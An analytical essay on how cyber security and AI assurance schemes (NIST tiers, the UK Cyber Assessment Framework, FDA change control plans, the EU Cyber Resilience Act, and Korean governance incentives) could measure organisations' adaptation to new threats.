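Tests with enough new and varied cases are expensive, and few organisations will pay for them unless a customer or regulator insists. Official assurance schemes, in which organisations measure themselves against published criteria, could create that demand. Several schemes already include adaptation, but their criteria mostly describe it in words, and someone has to judge whether an organisation meets them.

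### The "Adaptive" tier in the US framework

*Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, from the US standards agency NIST (2024), describes four tiers of risk management: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. An organisation in the top tier learns from its past and current security work, uses "predictive indicators" and "responds in a timely and effective manner to evolving, sophisticated threats".

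The framework doesn't define "timely", so a company that protects its systems within 32 hours and one that takes three weeks could both claim the top tier. The top two tiers are also hard to tell apart, because an organisation in the lower one, Repeatable, already updates its practices regularly as threats change and has consistent methods for responding to new risks.

The tiers don't require an outside assessor either. NIST (2024) explains in *Using the CSF Tiers* that an organisation's leaders generally choose which tier it should meet. They can also rewrite the tier descriptions, which NIST calls a "notional illustration". Two companies that both report Tier 4 may therefore have used different definitions. That does little harm in internal planning, which is the tiers' main purpose, but it makes a tier poor evidence for a customer comparing suppliers.

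### Expert judgement in the UK

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* is more demanding. It groups 41 outcomes under 14 principles. Assessors use lists of typical good and bad signs to judge each outcome "achieved", "not achieved" or, in some cases, "partially achieved". The framework has no overall score. Each regulator decides which outcomes matter most in its sector and how fully organisations must achieve them. Nearly all UK bodies with powers over cyber security now use the framework, according to Computer Weekly.

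NCSC designed the framework to discourage "tick-box exercises", and several outcomes concern adaptation:

| Outcome | Part of what "achieved" requires | What a measurement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Response plan | The plan covers the likely effects of known attacks and of possible attacks "previously unseen" | Results of an exercise with an attack the planners did not foresee |
| Skills of monitoring staff | Staff may go beyond the fixed process to investigate non-standard threats | Share of unusual simulated attacks they notice |
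| Exercises | Routine exercises test every part of the response | Times to detect, contain and recover |
| Learning from incidents | The organisation completes the most important improvements "promptly" | Days to completion, and whether the same attack still works |

The first row refers directly to novelty, and a plan that covers only known and well-understood attacks earns "partially achieved" at best. But the assessor is judging a plan, and the exercises don't necessarily test that plan on anything new, since their scenarios come from past incidents, experience or threat intelligence. An organisation could achieve both outcomes without ever facing an attack it hadn't prepared for.

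One weakness of the three response clocks is that they reward haste. The framework guards against this, because an organisation that makes "knee jerk" changes after an incident, without proper analysis and testing, doesn't achieve the outcome on learning from incidents.

The British government applies the framework to its own critical systems through a scheme called GovAssure, in which an independent reviewer checks each organisation's self-assessment. UK Government Security's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026) is an example report with invented data. In it, a fictional ministry claims to meet both outcomes under the "Lessons Learned" principle, but the reviewer accepts only one. A principle counts as met only if all its outcomes are, so this one changes from "met" to "not met".

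The score "1 of 2 outcomes met" doesn't measure how fast or how well the ministry learns. If the ministry cut its average repair time from 30 days to 10, its score would stay the same as long as the reviewer considered both times prompt.

Independent review is still useful. GovAssure had covered 58 critical systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps in their resilience, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. UK Government Security guidance also lets organisations achieve an outcome through alternative good practice or compensating controls. This gives them room to adapt but makes assessments somewhat less consistent, since two reviewers may disagree about what is good enough.

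### A national metric without a score

Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre assesses whole countries. Its paper *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) lists 59 indicators in ten areas, including law enforcement, education and defence. The centre developed the indicators over two years with more than 200 experts and tried the metric in three countries.

Despite the name, the published document contains no scoring rule, weights or thresholds. Each indicator is a statement that an assessor can accept or reject, and 12 of the 59 include some form of the word "consider". Others require a review. For example, one requires that the country has reviewed its cybercrime laws with respect to AI and adapted them if necessary. A country can meet this requirement with a review that changes nothing. That may be the right result, but an assessor can't use the indicator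 to distinguish a sound decision to leave the law alone from a superficial review.

Another indicator is whether organisations have considered how well their controls work against emerging AI risks and updated them accordingly. An assessor could measure this by choosing a recent public warning and recording how many days a sample of affected organisations took to change their controls. The centre calls the metric "adaptive" because it intends to revise the indicators as AI develops. Those revisions will make results from different years harder to compare.

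### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure the gaps in such documents. Five researchers read three AI frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. Four industry experts checked the findings, and the final list contained 136 concerns.

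The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and combined them into a risk score. If the two ratings are multiplied, as is usual, a likely (4) and critical (3) concern scores 12 out of 20. From these ratings, the researchers calculated that the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

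These percentages are less objective than they look. They are shares of a list the researchers compiled themselves, and the ratings are judgements about wording rather than measured breach rates. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can agree and still misjudge how often a vague sentence leads to a breach. Multiplying the ratings also ranks an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4 = 4) below an occasional moderate problem (3 × 2 = 6). As Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge, the UK toolkit and ALTAI were not written as security standards, although some organisations use them that way.

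The audit recommends more specific and prescriptive requirements. These need not lead to longer checklists, because a requirement can be specific without naming the threat. For example, "establish within 24 hours whether a newly published flaw affects your systems" is more precise than "respond promptly to new threats", and it applies even to flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Approving a plan for change

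If every update to an AI medical device needed a new application, manufacturers would have little reason to improve devices already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a December 2024 version.

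Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, though other changes may still need one.

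Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for new scanner models and release an update only if the new version finds at least 92% of fractures and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy bones. Retraining it to find tumours would fall outside the plan. Much like Sangfor's limits for releasing an updated filter, this rule measures whether each update succeeded, but not how soon the company would notice that the software was failing on a new scanner.

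The limits also need a fixed point of comparison. If the plan only limited each update to a one-point loss from the previous version, 12 updates could lose 12 points without breaking the rule. An absolute minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally authorised, prevents this.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar provision in Article 43(4). A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA reviews the plan for changes before authorising a device, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a plan may go into use without outside review.

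Both approaches suit foreseeable changes better than new threats. In March 2026, Sangfor could not have listed the 15 threat scenarios it would face by the end of June, but it could have described its update process and release limits. The regulator would have to accept a description this general for the plan to cover unexpected changes, but approving a very broad plan means approving changes that nobody has examined.

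### When the threat changes and the product does not

A change control plan covers changes to the product, but *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that a product can become insecure without changing, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act isn't prepared for this. The Act covers products with digital elements, such as cameras and robots. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, deal with vulnerabilities and supply updates, but it doesn't require products to be flawless. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027.

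According to Mayoral-Vilches, this approach rests on four assumptions, all of which AI agents that find and exploit flaws undermine:

| Assumption | What AI agents change | Can the Act cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Manufacturers learn of more flaws than they can fix | Yes, if regulators judge how well manufacturers set priorities |
| A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale | An agent may find an old flaw a week later | No |
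| Exploitation is rare and noticeable | Constant automated attacks make reports of "active exploitation" uninformative | No |
| Repairs keep pace with discovery | Attackers can use a flaw before an update arrives | No |

For the last row, Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and working attacks. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The downward trend is credible, but the data exclude flaws for which no attack exists, and attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of flaws disclosed in 2026. If the years refer to disclosure, the fall is also exaggerated, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 can't yet have a delay of 771 days.

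A manufacturer must keep handling vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period, so the claim that the certificate can be false within a week is also too strong. However, the finding that the product had no known exploitable flaws when it went on sale can quickly go out of date.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes six remedies. Three need only official guidance:

- accept well-documented priorities as compliance
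- review whether the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines are still suitable
- recognise automated defence as a way to meet the existing duties

The European Commission's draft guidance, open for consultation until March 2026, concentrated on remote processing and open-source software, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

The other three need new rules:

- recheck products continuously or at intervals
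- test them against a stated level of attacker capability that officials update regularly
- reassess them when threats change materially, and tie the length of support to attackers' capabilities

These three would come closest to measuring adaptation, because regular retesting would show when protection failed and how long the manufacturer took to restore it. Stating the level of attacker capability would also give testers the same resource limit, but results from before and after a change to that level would not be directly comparable.

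To show that continuous defence can work, the paper reports attacks by an AI agent on two robots, with and without a defence product from the author's company, Alias Robotics. With the product, the share of attack goals reached fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. But the product combines an AI defender with a firewall and other conventional protection. A third test with only the conventional parts would show how much the AI defender contributed. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that such a defender needs human supervision, costs money and gives attackers a new target.

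### Why a manager sticks to the standard

Better measures will change little if managers are safer ignoring them. The Korean practitioner behind the three response clocks, who writes as windshock, argues in *Why Korean security governance does not change* that managers in Korea are. In windshock's account, a company's head of security can pass an evaluation by following the standard, and after a breach, "we followed the standard" is a strong defence. A manager who departs from the standard may protect the company better but will take the blame personally if something goes wrong.

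Some made-up numbers show how strong this incentive can be:

| | Manager follows the standard | Manager departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach in a year | 5% | 3% |
| Company's expected loss, if a breach costs 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Personal cost to the manager of a breach | 1 | 10 |
| Personal cost of explaining the departure to auditors | 0 | 0.1 |
| Manager's expected personal cost | 0.05 | 0.40 |

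The company is better off if the manager departs from the standard, but the manager is eight times worse off. Protecting the manager from blame isn't enough to solve this. If it reduced the manager's personal loss from a breach from 10 to 1, their expected loss would still be 0.13, mostly because of the audit. For departing from the standard to be worthwhile for the manager, the loss from having to explain it would also have to fall below 0.02.

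The manager's situation is closer to an ordinary conflict of interest with the employer than to a prisoner's dilemma, the essay's comparison, because the manager's best choice doesn't depend on what other managers do. A company can reduce this conflict through its own rules on blame and reward. The government agencies do have a coordination problem. In the essay's account, policymakers wait for auditors to accept independent judgement, while auditors wait for a standard they can cite. Certification bodies and consultants benefit from complexity, so a new threat tends to produce more checklist items. These scenes are thought experiments based on public incentives, not interviews or survey data.

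Korea's Board of Audit can already excuse officials who acted proactively and in the public interest, without intent or gross negligence, and officials can ask for its view in advance. According to windshock, cyber security lacks laws, professional standards or ministry guidelines that the Board could cite to accept a decision as reasonable.

At a legal forum in June 2026, reported by DigitalToday, the lawyer Jeong Se-jin proposed rewarding companies with strong response capabilities and reducing penalties for "good-faith failure", meaning a breach that occurs despite sufficient measures. A court would then have to decide which measures were sufficient. The easiest test would be a list of required measures, so the reform could increase reliance on checklists.

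*Korean Security Governance Is Accelerating in the Wrong Direction* proposes adding response times to audits and giving credit for well-reasoned, documented departures from the standard. It argues that organisations will game any evaluation, so officials should choose one in which gaming at least encourages faster responses. It warns against requiring the use of AI tools, because companies would simply collect proof that they had bought some.

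Customers and insurers might act if government doesn't do so first. In *Can the market move governance?*, windshock suggests that buyers could ask suppliers for their recent response times and that insurers could use them when setting premiums. Companies would start by measuring themselves privately, because public ratings carry legal and reputational risks.

For now, though, insurers have better evidence for rewarding a checklist than for rewarding fast response times. Cyber Essentials users make far fewer claims, but nobody has shown that companies with faster response times do. A large insurer could test this. If 2% of slow responders and 1% of fast responders made a claim each year, the insurer would need to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

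### The reply from legal certainty

Fixed requirements give companies legal certainty, so they can plan and budget before a product goes on sale. Some of these proposals would reduce that certainty. If regulators reassessed products whenever threats changed "materially", a manufacturer could lose its certificate without having done anything, and a court might have to decide whether the change was material.

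Measures of adaptation also make it harder to treat companies equally. Suppose two equally capable companies each receive ten warnings in a year. One gets mostly simple warnings and responds in 12 hours on average, while the other gets mostly complicated ones and averages 40 hours. A 24-hour limit would penalise the second company for bad luck. Comparing the companies only on warnings that affect both would be fairer, but would leave fewer cases to measure.

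Neither objection rules out measuring adaptation, because a rule can set out what organizations must do without specifying the threats in advance. The first Korean essay cites a US directive, BOD 22-01, which requires action by set deadlines on vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The organizations it covers know their duty before they know which vulnerabilities it will apply to. But such a rule still produces only a pass or a fail, and it can encourage hasty patches.

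Fixed requirements also set a minimum that good results elsewhere can't offset. A company without backups shouldn't pass just because its staff respond quickly, since one ransomware attack could destroy its data.

### Fixed items as a floor

Several systems already combine the two approaches. The EU requires financial firms to set targets for recovery time, and requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration testing. In the UK, Cyber Essentials covers the basics, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that it continues to grow. Operators of essential services face the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. In September 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre published documents for a scheme to assure providers of simulated attacks, described in its *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*.

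How a mixed scheme combines its parts can change who passes. Suppose it awards up to 60 points for basic controls and 40 for adaptation, and a company needs 70 points to pass:

| | Basic controls (of 60) | Adaptation (of 40) | Total | Result if points are added | Result if all basic controls are compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 40 | 80 | Pass | Fail |
| Company B | 60 | 15 | 75 | Pass | Pass, with a separate adaptation grade of 15 out of 40 |
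| Company C | 60 | 5 | 65 | Fail | Pass, with a separate adaptation grade of 5 out of 40 |

Adding the points lets A make up for missing a third of the basic controls. Making the controls compulsory prevents this, but C then passes even though it hardly adapts, so a customer needs to see the separate grade. A regulator could also set a minimum for adaptation, but there are only a few new threats a year, so a company near that minimum might pass or fail by chance.

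The compulsory part can again become the most that organisations do if auditors penalise departures from it. The British practice of accepting alternative controls would help, provided the organisation can show that its alternative meets the same goal.

Drafters can also use results from the adaptation part to keep the list of compulsory controls up to date. If many organisations fail against the same new attack and one control reliably stops it, the drafters can add that control to the next edition. They would also have to remove controls that no longer help, because otherwise the list would keep growing.
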